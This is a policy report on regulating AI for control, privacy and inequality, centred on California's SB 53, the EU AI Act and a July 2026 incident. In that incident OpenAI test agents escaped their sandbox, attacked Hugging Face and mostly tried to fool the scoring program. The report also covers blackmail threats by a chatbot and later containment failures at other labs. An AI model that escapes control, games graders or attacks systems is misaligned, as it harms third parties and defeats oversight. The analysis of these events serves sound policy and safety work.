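# Regulating AI to prevent loss of control, protect privacy and limit inequality

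## The three risks and the tools regulators have

AI regulation is the law that governs how companies and public bodies build, sell and use artificial intelligence. Some of it is new, such as the AI Act that the European Union adopted in 2024. California, New York and Illinois have since enacted laws that require transparency, safety frameworks and incident reports from the developers of the most capable models, according to *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), a report by the think tank AEI. Much of the rest is older law on data protection, employment and tax, which applies to AI systems even where its drafters never considered them.

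Governments often use these laws to keep AI systems under human control, protect privacy, and stop AI from widening inequality. Each of these goals covers several distinct problems, and a law that fixes one problem can leave related ones unsolved.

### Loss of control

The most widely backed definition of loss of control comes from the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare et al., 2026), a scientific review whose advisory panel includes nominees from over 30 countries and international organisations. The report defines it as a situation in which nobody controls one or more general-purpose AI systems any longer, and regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. Unintended behaviour alone does not meet this definition. For example, an early version of one leading chatbot told a user that it could blackmail and expose them, which nobody intended, but the company could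 still change or withdraw the chatbot.

The severe scenarios require three conditions. The system must be capable of undermining human control, for example by evading monitoring and carrying out long plans. It must have a propensity to do so, either because someone instructs it to or because training left it with goals its developers did not intend. And people must deploy it in a setting that gives it the opportunity, such as a power grid or cloud platform where it has permission to run code or move money. Some experts think human extinction is a plausible outcome, while others expect that systems will never acquire the capabilities or that monitoring will catch the behaviour first.

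Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, sort cases of lost control by severity (how many people an event harms, and how badly) and persistence (how hard it is to stop). A *deviation* causes some harm or inconvenience and is fairly easy to contain. For example, an agent might escape a test environment, and engineers might switch it off the same afternoon before it does much damage. *Bounded* loss of control does great damage, and people can end it only with difficulty and perhaps at great cost. *Strict* loss of control is permanent and as severe as an event can be, such as human extinction. The *International AI Safety Report*'s definition seems to begin somewhere inside the bounded category, and it leaves out deviations.

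Some legal definitions of loss of control are broader. Stix and colleagues point out that the code of practice for the EU AI Act does not necessarily treat loss of control as irreversible. A US Senate bill from Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would count a system that operates beyond the scope its operators intended. Read literally, that covers a coding assistant that edits a file in the wrong folder. A broad definition gives regulators early warnings, but it also produces false alarms, and enough of those could lead people to dismiss the whole risk as speculative.

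### Privacy

The 2025 *International AI Safety Report* assessed privacy, but the 2026 edition narrowed its scope to risks at the frontier of AI capabilities and left privacy out. Privacy law, which long predates those capabilities, applies to *personal data*, meaning information relating to an identified or identifiable person.

The simplest problem is data collection. A company that trains a chatbot on public web pages gathers names, photographs, complaints and old forum posts from people who have never dealt with the company. Rules on collection cover whether the company had a legal basis for taking the data, whether it told anyone, and whether it will delete the data on request.

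Those rules do much less about inference, where a system works out a fact that the person never disclosed. Suppose someone asks a chatbot which foods to avoid while taking warfarin, a blood thinner. The user has not mentioned a diagnosis, but warfarin is prescribed for a short list of heart and clotting conditions. The company can now guess at the user's medical history from one harmless-looking sentence, which it may have collected with full consent. Deleting the sentence later does not help if the company has already added the guess to an advertising profile.

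Surveillance is the systematic observation of people by a state or a company, and its harm comes from accumulating records. Any passer-by can see a person walk into a clinic, a union office or a mosque, but a network of cameras with facial recognition can record every such visit in a city and sort them by name. People who know this may stay at home, so surveillance can restrict where they go and whom they meet even if nobody misuses the records.

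### Inequality

Inequality is a broader risk still. At the smallest scale, it arises in individual decisions, when a program ranks job applicants, prices a loan or flags a benefit claim and treats some people worse because of their race, sex, age or disability. This can happen without anyone intending it. A hiring filter that rejects applicants with a two-year gap in their employment does not use applicants' sex, but it will reject more women than men if more women have taken time out to raise children. Lawyers call it *disparate impact* when a rule or system that is neutral on its face disadvantages a protected group.

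A perfectly even-handed hiring program can still belong to an economy in which workers are losing ground to owners. Economists measure that division with the *labour share*:

*labour share = total pay of workers ÷ national income*

If a country has a national income of $100 billion and workers receive $60 billion of it in wages and benefits, its labour share is 60%. If automation then raises national income to $120 billion and pay to $66 billion, workers are 10% better off, but the labour share falls to 55% because owners' income rises by 35%, from $40 billion to $54 billion. The labour share is a rough measure of inequality between people, since a worker with a pension fund is also an owner.

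AI is also concentrated in certain firms and countries. Our World in Data reported in December 2026, using data from the research nonprofit Epoch AI, that the seven models with the largest known training runs all came from OpenAI, xAI, Meta or Google. Countries differ in what AI they build and how much they use it. According to Bengio and colleagues, more than half the population in some countries used AI by early 2026, while the rate probably remained below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America. National wage policies and discrimination laws do not address this gap between countries.

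### The instruments

| Instrument | How it works |
|---|---|
| Disclosure | Developers publish or file information, such as a safety plan or an incident report |
| Safety duties before release | Developers test a model and reduce the risks they find before others can use it |
| Prohibitions | The law bans a practice or product outright |
| Individual rights | People can see, correct or delete their data, or contest a decision |
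| Audits | An examiner checks a system, or a company's claims about it, against a standard |
| Liability | Whoever causes harm compensates the people who suffered it |
| Taxes and transfers | The state takes part of the gains and pays it out, or changes the price of an activity |

*Strategic Alignment Patterns in National AI Policies* (2025) summarises a typology that divides policy instruments into regulatory, economic and soft. Taxes and transfers are economic, and most of the other rows in the table are regulatory. The table omits soft instruments, such as voluntary commitments by companies, because nobody can enforce them.

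When a regulatory tool takes effect matters more than what type of tool it is. Liability applies after the damage, which suits a rejected job applicant, whom a court can compensate. It is very poorly suited to strict loss of control, because there may be no defendant able to pay and, at the extreme, no court. Safety duties and prohibitions apply earlier, but they require the regulator to guess at future harms. Disclosure prevents harm only if someone reads the report and has the power to act on it.

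### Tinbergen's rule

One measure, even if well designed, may not be able to serve all three goals. The economist Jan Tinbergen showed that a government pursuing several independent goals generally needs at least as many independent policy instruments.

The reasoning is a matter of counting equations. Suppose a regulator has one dial, *z*, the strictness of a safety-testing duty, and two goals: a level of control, *y₁*, and a level of equality, *y₂*. Each responds to the dial and to outside circumstances, *u*:

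*y₁ = a₁z + u₁*

*y₂ = a₂z + u₂*

To hit a target for control, the regulator solves the equation for *y₁*, which fixes *z*. That value of *z* then determines equality through its own equation. A second instrument, *w*, adds a term to each equation (*b₁w* and *b₂w*), and two equations in two unknowns normally have a solution. They do not if *w* moves the two goals in the same proportion as *z* does (*a₁b₂ = a₂b₁*), because *w* is then effectively the same instrument as *z*. The rule therefore requires independent instruments.

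The standard example is a central bank that sets one interest rate and aims at both inflation and employment. It will generally miss both targets, according to the model in *Tinbergen Rules the Taylor Rule*. The idea has always applied beyond monetary policy. In *Problems of planning economic policy*, a reprint of a 1959 essay, Tinbergen (1998) listed equitable distribution, justice and freedom among the aims of policy, and observed that beyond a certain point, a fairer distribution means achieving less of the other aims.

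A duty to test the largest AI models before release may reduce the risk of loss of control. It does not help an applicant rejected by a small, cheap ranking program, and it leaves labour's share of income roughly unchanged. Making the duty strict enough to protect wages would hold back the whole industry. Economists who would leave redistribution to the tax system reason in much the same way.

Regulatory tools can also affect goals other than the ones they target. Ansari (2026) notes in *Beyond Training* that monitoring each query to a model directly affects its users' privacy, while monitoring training runs does not. Bruegel, a Brussels think tank, complains that the European Commission typically acknowledges how deregulation affects efficiency but not how it affects who gets what. It argues that this leads to unrealistic goals, such as EU companies using as much data as American ones with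 no loss of European privacy standards.

The rule is weaker than it looks, though. It applies to instruments, and a single statute can contain several, as the EU AI Act does with its prohibitions, disclosure requirements and safety duties. It also assumes exact numerical targets, whereas many AI laws set minimum standards, and one instrument can sometimes meet several of those. Finally, it assumes that the government knows how much each instrument affects each target. Nobody knows this for AI, and under such uncertainty economists often advise spreading the effort over more instruments, as an investor spreads money over several shares.

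*Incentive Aware AI Regulations* (2026) proves that a regulator who can guarantee perfect market outcomes on each criterion separately may fail when one law requires providers to meet all of them together. Roughly, the set of providers that fail at least one test is non-convex, and a regulator who fills in the gaps to be safe will exclude some providers that pass every test. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* (2026) offers a compatible practical view, that good regulation will probably depend less on one exhaustive statute than on documentation, evaluation standards and reporting duties that work together.

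### Training compute as a legal threshold

Laws aimed at preventing loss of control have to specify which models they cover. Most use training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A common rule of thumb estimates training compute as six times the number of parameters (the values that training adjusts) times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. The largest version of Meta's Llama 3.1 has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens. That gives about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, the figure Epoch AI lists for it.

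The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose AI model, one that can do many kinds of tasks, poses *systemic risk* if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Systemic risk is the Act's term for large-scale risk specific to the most capable models. According to *Explaining frontier model* (Rijo, 2026), California and New York set the threshold for a *frontier model* ten times higher, at 10²⁶ FLOP.

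Compute appeals to lawmakers for practical reasons. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that there are fairly authoritative ways to measure it, that a developer can estimate it before building the model, and that the data centre operator may be able to check it. Compute also correlates, at least loosely, with a model's capability.

Frontier models outgrow any fixed compute threshold. Our World in Data reports that training compute for notable models has grown about 4.3-fold a year since 2010, or tenfold about every 19 months. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, took an estimated 9.4 × 10²⁶ FLOP, 94 times the EU line. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10²⁶ FLOP by the start of 2027 and over 200 by the start of 2030. For the lower EU line, which was meant to cover a handful of models,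 *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* forecasts between 103 and 306 models by the end of 2028. Experts and EU governments had urged the Commission to update its threshold, which reflects the technology of 2023, but Bertuzzi (2026) reported in April that it had not committed to doing so.

Some capable models fall below the compute threshold. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said on December 4, 2026 that the company had trained most of that year's Claude models with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier. *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese-language report from IT之家, adds that McCandlish credited better algorithms for much of the recent progress. Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it backed SB 53, California's incident-reporting law, but since June it has recommended a threshold of 10²⁵.

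That proposal is meant to prevent loss of control, but it could also worsen inequality by concentrating the industry. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that a compute threshold about a hundred times below the leading models could burden smaller developers and give better-funded laboratories an edge, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

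Compute that a company uses after training does not count toward training-compute thresholds. Ansari argues that a capability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP of training in one design may need only 10²⁴ in another if the model compensates by sampling many answers or reasoning at greater length. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that existing regimes rely on figures that developers report themselves and have no independent technical means of verifying them. Where developers disclose too little, Epoch AI estimates some language models' compute from their benchmark scores, with an average error of a factor of 2.2, which is easily enough to put a model on the wrong side of a threshold.

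Other measures also have gaps. OpenAI has proposed limits based partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any further training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, calls loss an excellent research tool but sees drawbacks in basing a limit on it. Pretraining loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage that teaches models to write code and solve science problems. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* treats compute as a first filter, an easy way to identify developers who may deserve a closer look. It seems unwise to rely on compute for much more than that.

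### The nine cases

The cases that follow include two for each risk, each using a different regulatory tool. To prevent loss of control, California relies on disclosure and the EU on safety duties. To protect privacy, data protection law gives people rights over the use of their data in chatbot training, while other rules ban facial recognition outright. To limit inequality, anti-discrimination rules cover individual hiring decisions, and taxes on automation address how income is divided. In the other three cases, the goals conflict. Companies that monitor users for danger intrude on their privacy, a slowdown in AI development could entrench the firms already ahead, and bills in the US Congress would give up state protections in exchange for federal safety audits.

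## California's incident-reporting law and the July 2026 breakout

California's SB 53 relies mainly on disclosure to prevent loss of control. The largest AI developers must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, follow it, and report certain serious incidents to the state. The law took effect on January 1, 2026. That July, models that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face. A state official later said that the incident fell below the reporting threshold.

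SB 53 was state senator Scott Wiener's second attempt to regulate leading AI companies. His earlier bill, SB 1047, would have required annual third-party audits of those companies and a "kill switch" for their models, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024, arguing that a law aimed only at the largest models could give the public a false sense of security. He then convened the experts who wrote *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which recommended a "trust but verify" approach. Wiener wrote SB 53 to put the report's advice into law.

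To satisfy opponents of the new bill, lawmakers dropped independent audits that would have begun in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, and limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2025). Newsom signed the amended bill on September 29, 2025.

### Who the law covers

The California Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) sets two thresholds. A *frontier developer* is anyone who has trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10²⁶ operations, including any later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. A *large frontier developer* is one that, together with its affiliates, also had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. A start-up with $40 million in revenue and one training run above the compute threshold would have to report incidents and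 publish basic facts about each new model, but it would not need a safety framework.

The compute threshold applies to individual models as well as to companies. Developers must report incidents involving frontier models, but the law only encourages them to report incidents involving smaller ones. Most of Anthropic's 2026 Claude models fall below the threshold, so if one of them broke out of a test, SB 53 would not require Anthropic to report it.

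Only a new statute can change the threshold. An earlier draft would have let the Attorney General adjust by regulation which developers the law covers, but the final version only calls for annual recommendations from the state's Department of Technology, the first by January 1, 2027. This is one reason Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025) opposes copying the law in Congress.

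### A framework that the company writes itself

Each large developer must publish a *frontier AI framework* that covers ten subjects. These include how the company decides that a model has dangerous capabilities, what it does about them, whether it uses outside assessors, and how it protects model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft. The framework must also cover risks from models that the company uses only internally, such as a model getting around human oversight.

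The law sets no minimum standard for any of this. A company could probably meet the requirement on outside assessors by writing that it consults them when it sees fit. It can also weaken its framework later, provided it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* cites a finding by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines.

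The state can fine a large developer that fails to comply with its own published framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had failed to comply with its framework when it released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. OpenAI had rated the model's cybersecurity capability as high, and the Midas Project read the framework as requiring extra safeguards against misaligned behaviour at that level. OpenAI replied that it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording ambiguous and said the safeguards applied only to models that also had long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It did not believe this model had that ability. The dispute shows a weakness in the law's design. Because a company writes its own framework, it can word it loosely, and an enforcer then has to prove a breach of that loose wording.

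Large developers must also publish a summary of their risk assessments with each new model. This duty begins when a company makes the model available to third parties, so it does not cover models used only inside the company. The company sends the state a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), by two researchers at the Institute for Law & AI, warns that under rules of this kind, a company has an incentive to assess less if it must report only what its assessments find and no law says how thorough they must be.

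### Deadlines, whistleblowers and penalties

A developer that discovers a *critical safety incident* has 15 days to report it to the California Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report can be very short. The state's form must cover the date, the reasons why the incident qualifies, a "short and plain statement" of what happened, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

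The public does not see these reports, which are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information. It may also pass individual reports to the governor, the legislature or federal agencies.

The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #63* notes that the state relies on employees to reveal violations because it has no routine way to look inside a company. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. They can go to the Attorney General or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the company has broken the law or that its work poses a specific and substantial danger to the public. If an employee shows that a disclosure contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it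 would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. The final amendments removed protection for contractors, which leaves a notable gap if a company hires outsiders to test its models.

Only the Attorney General can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation. For a company just over the revenue threshold, the maximum is about 0.2% of a year's revenue. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law without risking this fine.

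### The breach at Hugging Face

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested how well two of its models could hack. One was GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since released, and the other was a more capable research prototype. The test used a set of cybersecurity problems called ExploitGym, and OpenAI turned off the filters that normally block hacking. OpenAI had told the models to hack within the test, but they left the test environment, reached the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a public repository for AI models and datasets.

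Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, gives most of the dates below.

| Date (2026) | Event |
|---|---|
| May | Irregular activity begins among OpenAI's agents, and the company detects some of it |
| July 8 | The main attack begins |
| July 11–13 | The attack peaks |
| July 16 | Hugging Face announces that an autonomous AI agent has breached its systems |
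| July 17 | OpenAI, as a customer, asks Hugging Face whether the breach affected OpenAI's data |
| July 19 | An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raises an alert |
| July 20 | OpenAI finds evidence that its own agents were responsible |
| July 21 | OpenAI says so publicly |
| July 29 | Hugging Face publishes its technical account |
| August 26 | OpenAI and two outside research groups publish their reports |

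The victim disclosed the attack first, and OpenAI asked whether its own data had been damaged before it learned that it was the source of the attack. OpenAI discovered its role about a week after the attack peaked. The company later acknowledged that some early signals could have led it to respond sooner.

Nobody was hurt, and the financial damage seems to have been limited. Hugging Face counted more than 17,000 automated actions and itself stopped the intrusion. In July it was still unclear whether the agents had taken data belonging to its customers or partners. The political consequences were larger. Attorney General Rob Bonta announced an investigation, and members of Congress demanded records from OpenAI, with little success.

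OpenAI let the research groups METR and Redwood Research examine part of the episode. They found that about 700 agents had joined the attack. At first the agents seemed to be looking for the test answers, but the two groups concluded that the agents could already produce answers and were mostly trying to fool the program that scored them. OpenAI restricted the review, and Mission Local reports that the researchers agreed not to investigate how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how well the company had responded.

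Other companies soon disclosed incidents of their own. Anthropic described four cases between July 30 and September 9 in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company said it had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. It judged their behaviour misaligned because they discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but found no attempt at concealment in those four cases. Meta also disclosed a breach, and Google later confirmed that its models had entered real companies' systems during tests, as The Indian Express reported in September.

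### Applying the four categories

Under SB 53, a developer must report any event that fits one of four kinds of critical safety incident. Two of the four depend on the law's definition of *catastrophic risk*, which sets a threshold for harm and lists types of conduct. The threshold is more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. The conduct is a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading the control of its developer or user.

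| Category of incident | The July event |
|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to a frontier model's weights, or their theft or alteration, that results in death or bodily injury | No injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised | The conduct fits, but the harm was far below the required scale |
| Loss of control of a frontier model that causes death or bodily injury | Arguably a loss of control, but no injury |
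| Deception by a frontier model against its developer, under further conditions | Disputed |

The agents carried out a cyberattack that no human had ordered, and they evaded their developer's control. The definition of catastrophic risk lists both actions. The event still falls outside the categories in the second and third rows because it caused no casualties or enormous losses.

The fourth category does not require harm, but an incident must meet three conditions. The model must use deceptive techniques against its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, it must do so outside an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", and it must do so in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

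Arnold and Llerena applied these conditions in July and thought the first was arguable, because it was not clear from public accounts whether the agents had tried to hide their actions. The case grew stronger in August, when METR and Redwood reported that nearly all of the agents' effort went into convincing the automated scorer that they had earned their answers legitimately. That looks like deception, but OpenAI's lawyers could argue that a test-scoring program is not part of the company's "controls or monitoring".

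The event probably meets the second condition. The statute excludes deceptive behaviour only where the evaluation was designed to elicit it. OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking in a closed environment and, as far as anyone outside the company knows, did not intend to elicit deception or an attack on a real business. KQED reported that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running, but the exclusion is narrower than that report suggests.

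Arnold and Llerena consider the third condition the hardest to meet. They reason that almost any gain in capability raises the potential for harm somewhat, and that a breach with little financial damage is far less severe than mass casualties. A fair counterargument is that if the law treats autonomous cyberattacks and evasion of control as routes to catastrophe, a model that has just done both to a real company is about as direct a demonstration of increased risk as is possible without a disaster.

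Requiring all three conditions makes the category much narrower than any one of them would. Suppose a company's lawyer thinks each condition is 70% likely to hold and treats them as independent. The chance that all three hold is then about 34% (0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7), so the lawyer can honestly advise the company that it probably has nothing to report.

The state's Office of Emergency Services took the same view of the July event. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director, said at a legislative hearing on August 10 that the event "did not meet the threshold" for reporting. A spokesperson later told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to cover every cybersecurity incident at an AI company. Snow spoke 16 days before METR and Redwood published their findings. His statement does not bind the courts or the Attorney General, who enforces the law.

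If the event had qualified, OpenAI's report would have been due on August 4, because the company found evidence of its agents' role on July 20. The report could have been a few lines in a confidential file. OpenAI's public statement of July 21 came two weeks before that deadline and contained more than the report would have needed to. The gap in the law therefore did the public very little harm in this case, but it would do far more if the company preferred to stay silent.

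### Evidence at low cost

Supporters of SB 53 see it as a way to learn before regulating further. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026), a multi-author report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, describes an "evidence dilemma" in which governments may entrench rules that don't work if they act too early, or leave society exposed if they wait. Companies hold most of the relevant expertise, so the law lets them design their own precautions but requires them to disclose the evidence for those precautions. Legislators can then write stricter rules for dangers that have appeared.

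The burden on companies is small because developers can include their disclosures in the model documentation they already publish. Reason Foundation's *California's AI law works by staying narrow* adds that nobody yet agrees on standards for dangerous AI behaviour. Detailed technical requirements written into law in 2025 might have been the wrong ones, whereas a disclosure rule lets companies experiment with precautions.

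The events of 2026 support the idea that governments need this information. In July, KQED observed that only OpenAI and Anthropic had publicly disclosed containment failures, and that the other developers' silence did not mean they had none. Within weeks Meta disclosed one, and Google followed. Reuters then tied OpenAI to a previously undisclosed incident in May, in which autonomous agents hijacked a German website. If regulators depend on voluntary disclosure, each company decides what they learn and when.

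All of this supports mandatory reporting in general. It gives much less support to California's specific requirement, which did not require a report on the Hugging Face breach or the incidents that followed it. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the privacy committee, said at the August hearing that no frontier company's models had met the incident thresholds when the law passed. She added that it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

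### Proof before the report

Arnold and Llerena argue that SB 53 requires companies to reach a conclusion before they report an incident, when the report is supposed to start the investigation needed to reach it. Someone has to investigate to know whether a model deceived its developer, or whether an event shows a rise in catastrophic risk. The categories that require actual harm have a related defect, since even without a confidential report, a government would almost certainly learn that an AI system had killed 50 people.

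The legislature's stated purpose makes a rule based on completed harm harder to defend. One of the findings in SB 53 is that timely reports let the government respond when advanced capabilities emerge that "may pose a threat to the public". A rule that requires reports only after harm has occurred cannot provide that early warning. This gap was visible as early as September 2025, when the San Francisco Public Press ran part of its coverage of the bill under the heading "no harm, no need to report".

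New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 copy this flaw. According to Arnold and Llerena, both define a critical safety incident in the same words as California's law, so an event that falls outside California's definition is not covered by the other two laws either. In Tinbergen's terms, the New York and Illinois laws add no independent instrument for incident reporting.

Some critics object to relying on disclosure. Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* (2026) compares SB 53 with a set of AI governance principles and finds only partial or vague alignment. It argues that managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, while SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions". Wiener told Mission Local he believed his first bill, SB 1047, would have covered the July breach. Nobody can test that,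 but the bill's audits would at least have given outsiders a reason to examine OpenAI's containment before it failed.

Under a broader duty, an agency that receives a report every time an AI agent strays outside its instructions may overlook the one that matters. Arnold and Llerena acknowledge this problem, and would require a short notice for many kinds of event and a full account for only the gravest. They would include an event if information about it would change what the government understands about the risk. This covers unexpected events, signs of advanced biological or cyber capability, and failures of safety or security, whether or not anyone suffered harm. The July breach meets nearly all of these criteria. They would also give agencies the power to write detailed reporting rules and to investigate, since a few lines on a form are not enough to explain how a company tested its models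 or how long it took to notice a problem.

### California's response

OpenAI, whose leaders had opposed SB 1047, asked California in August to strengthen SB 53. According to Fortune (2026), it wanted the law to require developers to monitor new models for serious incidents during training and evaluation, and to tighten cybersecurity throughout development. Some suspected that OpenAI wanted to burden its rivals. Even so, the proposal addresses a weakness in the law, because the 15-day reporting deadline runs from the day a company discovers an incident. A company that monitors its models badly may therefore never trigger the deadline. OpenAI itself did not notice its own agents' attack for about a week.

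But OpenAI's proposed definition of a serious incident was narrow. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* quotes the definition as covering conduct that could bypass a third party's security controls and compromise its confidential information. The attack on Hugging Face fits that definition, but a model that escaped its test environment and moved only within OpenAI's own network would not, although the failure of control would be much the same. On July 20 OpenAI had disclosed that another unreleased model had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The definition would probably exclude that incident too, unless the model also compromised someone's confidential information.

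In September Newsom signed two laws meant to strengthen independent checks on AI. SB 813 creates a framework for certifying *independent verification organisations*, which assess AI models and systems for safety risks. AB 1405 creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence, transparency and integrity. According to CBS News' *California adopts new AI laws requiring independent audits, assessments*, the governor called them the first such standards in the country.

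The review of the July breach shows why auditors' independence needs legal protection. METR and Redwood did valuable work, but OpenAI chose them, decided what they could see and ruled some questions out. A registry with integrity standards could make such limits harder to impose, but it cannot help much if a developer can choose not to invite an auditor. As the governor's office describes them, the two laws create a supply of qualified assessors but do not require frontier developers to use them.

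On September 18 Newsom issued *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026), which cited AI agents that had worked to defeat their developers' security protocols. He told state agencies to speed up both new laws and asked a group of experts how to update California's AI safety rules, including how to shut down a dangerous model. Kuang (2026) points out in *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* that this revived parts of the bill Newsom had vetoed two years earlier.

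On November 10, Carnegie published a report on how to implement SB 53. Ziosi and colleagues want California to keep the "trust but verify" model and make it work. They identify several early choices that will shape it for years, including which companies the law should cover, how detailed the frameworks should be, and how officials should triage incident reports. They also urge the state to strengthen the organisations that evaluate models and ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents. They call SB 53 a critical first step and say that others should follow.

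The governor's experts went further eight days later. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), they recommended that the state set baseline safety standards for all AI companies and require independent testing during training, development and deployment. They also recommended expanding incident reporting, letting the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and creating a power to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input.

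Officials can't order a shutdown until monitoring detects a problem. The July attack peaked a week before OpenAI knew that its agents were involved, and officials didn't know either, so they couldn't have ordered the company to stop it. Of the November proposals, independent testing during development would probably have had the best chance of exposing weak containment in time.

Most of these recommendations would need legislation, and bills in Congress could override state rules before California finishes writing them. In early December, Newsom was planning another order, which would let agencies prepare to implement new AI safety laws before the legislature passes them, according to *With Becerra in the wings, Newsom moves to speed up new AI* (Wolffe, 2026). If legislators adopt the November proposals, California will have moved from disclosure to binding safety duties, the approach the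 EU chose for its most capable models in 2024.

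## The EU's safety duties for the most capable models

The EU AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to look for large-scale risks, including loss of control, and reduce them to an acceptable level before release. These duties took effect on August 2, 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. It has since questioned OpenAI and Anthropic about the AI agents that escaped from their tests in the summer of 2026. Lawyers disagree about whether the Act covers those escapes, because they happened during testing.

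### Article 55 and the Code of Practice

Under the Act, a model poses systemic risk if its capabilities match or exceed those of the most advanced models. A model that exceeds the threshold of 10²⁵ operations is presumed to meet this test, but the company can rebut the presumption by showing that the model is less capable than the figure suggests. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold if it is as capable as those above it.

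Article 55 of the Act gives the companies behind these models four duties:

- evaluate the model, including by having testers try to make it misbehave
- assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level
- record and report serious incidents
- protect the model and its hardware against theft and intrusion

Article 55 is very short, so most of the detail is in a code of practice that independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. The experts who chaired the drafting assumed that only 5 to 15 companies would have these duties, according to their statement in the Future of Life Institute's copy of the *Safety & Security Chapter*. Signing the code is voluntary. OpenAI and Anthropic signed, but a company that declines, as Meta did in 2025, must still show that it complies with Article 55 in some other way.

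### Identify, analyse, decide, mitigate

Before it releases a model, a company that has signed the Code must go through four steps:

1. It identifies the systemic risks that the model could pose and writes scenarios of how each could lead to harm.
2. It analyses each risk with tests of the model, incident records, forecasts and other evidence, and estimates how likely and how severe the harm would be.
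3. It decides whether each risk, and all of them together, are acceptable.
4. If they are not, it adds safeguards and starts again from the first step.

Under the Code, the company may release the model, develop it further or use it only once it has judged the risks acceptable. Companies must also run lighter tests throughout development, at points they choose in advance, such as each time training compute reaches a certain level.

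The third step depends on *risk tiers*, which the company defines by measurable capabilities. At least one tier must be higher than any the model has reached, and the company must add a safety margin in case its tests are weak or the model improves later. Suppose a company decides that a model needs stronger safeguards once it can copy itself to an outside server in 20% of attempts, and tests show a rate of 14%. A safety margin of five percentage points would leave the model under the limit, but a margin of ten would put it over.

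The Code does not fix the tier or the margin, so a company still largely writes the standard it has to meet, as in California. But the Code is stricter than California's law in other ways. The company's safety framework must be at least "state of the art", and the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises these models, receives an unredacted copy. The Office also receives a report on each model that explains why the remaining risks are acceptable and what conditions would make them unacceptable. The report must include the results of all relevant tests, with at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs from each test, so officials can check some of the raw evidence behind the company's conclusion.

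### What the Code requires on loss of control

The Code defines loss of control as the risk of humans "losing the ability to reliably direct, modify, or shut down a model". This is broader than the *International AI Safety Report*'s definition. A model that ignored shutdown commands for an afternoon would arguably meet the Code's definition. The Code lists possible causes, including deception, self-replication, resistance to changes in a model's goals, and a model creating or improving other AI systems without human direction.

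Loss of control is one of four risks that companies must always assess. The others are large-scale cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats. For all four, companies must use measurable tiers and can't substitute looser criteria.

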